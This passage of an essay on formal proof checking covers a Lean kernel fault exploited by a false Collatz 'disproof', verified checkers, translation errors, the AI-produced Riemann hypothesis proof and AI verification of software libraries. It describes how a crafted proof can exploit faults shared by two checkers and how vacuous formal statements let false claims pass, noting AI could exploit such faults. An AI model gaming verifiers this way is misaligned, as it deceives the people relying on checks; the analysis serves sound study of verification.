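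Claude also wrote one of the checkers, but people wrote nanoda and Lean's kernel, so nobody has to rely on Claude's alone. As with DNA programs, agreement between checkers can't expose a mistake they share. Four months earlier, a false proof had got past two of the checkers.

### The kernel fault of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

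The proof was wrong. It relied on Lean's kernel skipping a check on one unusual kind of definition. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

Nanoda had a different fault, which its author had fixed a week earlier, and the proof was constructed to exploit both faults. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

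The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was less reassured, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in computer security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That partly answers Paulson, but these mistakes came from a deliberate search, and nanoda had not stopped a false proof that was already in circulation.

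The Collatz case also shows why multiplying probabilities would be a mistake here. If two checkers each missed one false proof in 1,000 by accident, both might miss only one in a million, but someone who searches for faults can build a proof that exploits faults in both. People also had good reason to examine Kumar's proof closely, because a disproof of Collatz would have been sensational. They might have been less suspicious of a false proof of a statement they expected to be true, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

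In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unprompted. But AI models had become very good at finding such faults, and he decided that the real remedy was a checker with its own proof of correctness. The resulting checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts can be interpreted in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If con-leche ever accepted a contradiction, set theory would therefore contain one too.

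The argument is slightly circular, because Lean's own kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But for this circularity to let a false theorem through, a fault in the kernel would have to have hidden a mistake in con-leche, and the theorem would have to exploit that mistake. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) points to another risk, a fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second language, Rust, and to help connect the two versions with a proof. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same fault. Con-ron also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

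### What no checker can do

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement. It can't tell whether that statement is the one people had in mind. Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3:
    a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive numbers. Suppose a Lean version says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n greater than 2. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal.

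This slip makes the theorem impossible to prove, so anyone who tried would find out. But an AI asked to settle the question could disprove the statement in one line, and a careless reader might think Fermat had been wrong.

Translation errors are more dangerous when they make a theorem too easy to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes one from a test of AI translators. The original text contained a deliberate mistake, stating that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from a condition that can't be met, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. In another study cited in the paper, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

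A Lean expert can catch such mistakes in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on far more code. When Buzzard wrote his post, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define these groups, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked that code carefully.

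He thought Axiom's proof was the strongest evidence that Axiom had stated the theorem correctly. This is partly right, because most random mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But a proof doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, but for about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proved an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw Lean code alongside the paper could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

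Even when the formal statement matches the written one, the formal proof may follow a different route. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a reader can't assume that every step in the paper is right. This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no paper. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that the general problem of resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but an expert can still compare one short statement with its Lean version.

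### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption knowing only that the hypothesis has been proved, but they need to understand the proof to extend its method to other problems.

The experts did not gain that understanding by certifying the proof. At 200 lines an hour, the reading rate from the dispute about DNA software, one person would need more than 42 working years to read it. In this respect it is more like a large neural network than an ordinary proof. Experts could still certify it because each step has to follow from earlier ones by known rules, whereas no such rules connect a network's weights.

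Mathematicians began to map the argument at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over the primes, across long intervals. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would make the sum exceed that bound somewhere, so no such zero exists. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros with a real part below 1/2. The hard estimate draws on parts of number theory in which Alpöge admits to having "little mastery".

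Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, the day after the proof's release, and a 265-page version a day later. The longer version derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. So the explanation for human readers still had large gaps, even though the Lean proof was complete.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein checked it the next day. The statements matched, and six checkers accepted the proof in a run of about five hours.

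At the same rate, one person could read 76,000 lines in about ten weeks, though reading formal code isn't the same as following the ideas. Sernau's team also made an edition written for readability, which has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the compact one. A good explanation may need more words than the shortest proof, and someone has to decide which steps matter.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it, unless the result was in doubt. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so Claude's 13-million-line formal proof added little to what mathematicians knew. The Navier–Stokes result was new, and its written proof was mostly incomprehensible, so the Lean version was important evidence that it was correct. The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case, because without Lean,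 an unreadable 250,000-page proof from an AI company would probably have convinced nobody.

### Proofs about ordinary software

People can also write formal proofs that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. A well-known example is the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Experts took years to specify and verify it.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

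The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that check whether a library crashes on generated inputs. The project automatically turned each test into a specification requiring that no input can make the library crash. Claude then had to prove that the library met the specification. In some cases, Claude found that it didn't because of a bug, and had to fix the bug first.

OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) states that the proofs cover every input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The report adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

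Because the proofs are about compiled code, they avoid a common problem with having an AI first rewrite a program in a language suited to proofs. The AI may leave something out, and the proof is then about the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced a model from a published research paper. That model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd.

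The properties proved for the 123 libraries are narrow. The main one is that a test program built from the library won't crash with a memory error, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it. This is valuable because attackers often exploit such errors. But the proof covers only the parts of the library that the test program uses, running one task at a time on one family of chips, RISC-V. It doesn't cover the code compiled for a laptop with a different chip, which is a different program. The proof also doesn't show that the library gives the right answers, so a library that calculated every date a day late could still pass.

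Some of the worst faults in earlier cases would also have passed a check for memory errors and crashes. New York's DNA program dropped loci without a memory error, and the Post Office's Horizon system could record one £8,000 delivery four times without crashing. To rule out the Horizon fault, someone would have had to write a specification about money, such as "record each barcode only once".

Some programs already have a precise specification. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the format's published standard. Few organisations have such a precise specification for their accounts, and a rule that sounds right can still be wrong. In two cases, different Horizon pouches apparently shared a barcode. A program correctly proved to record each barcode only once would have left a real delivery out of the accounts in both cases.
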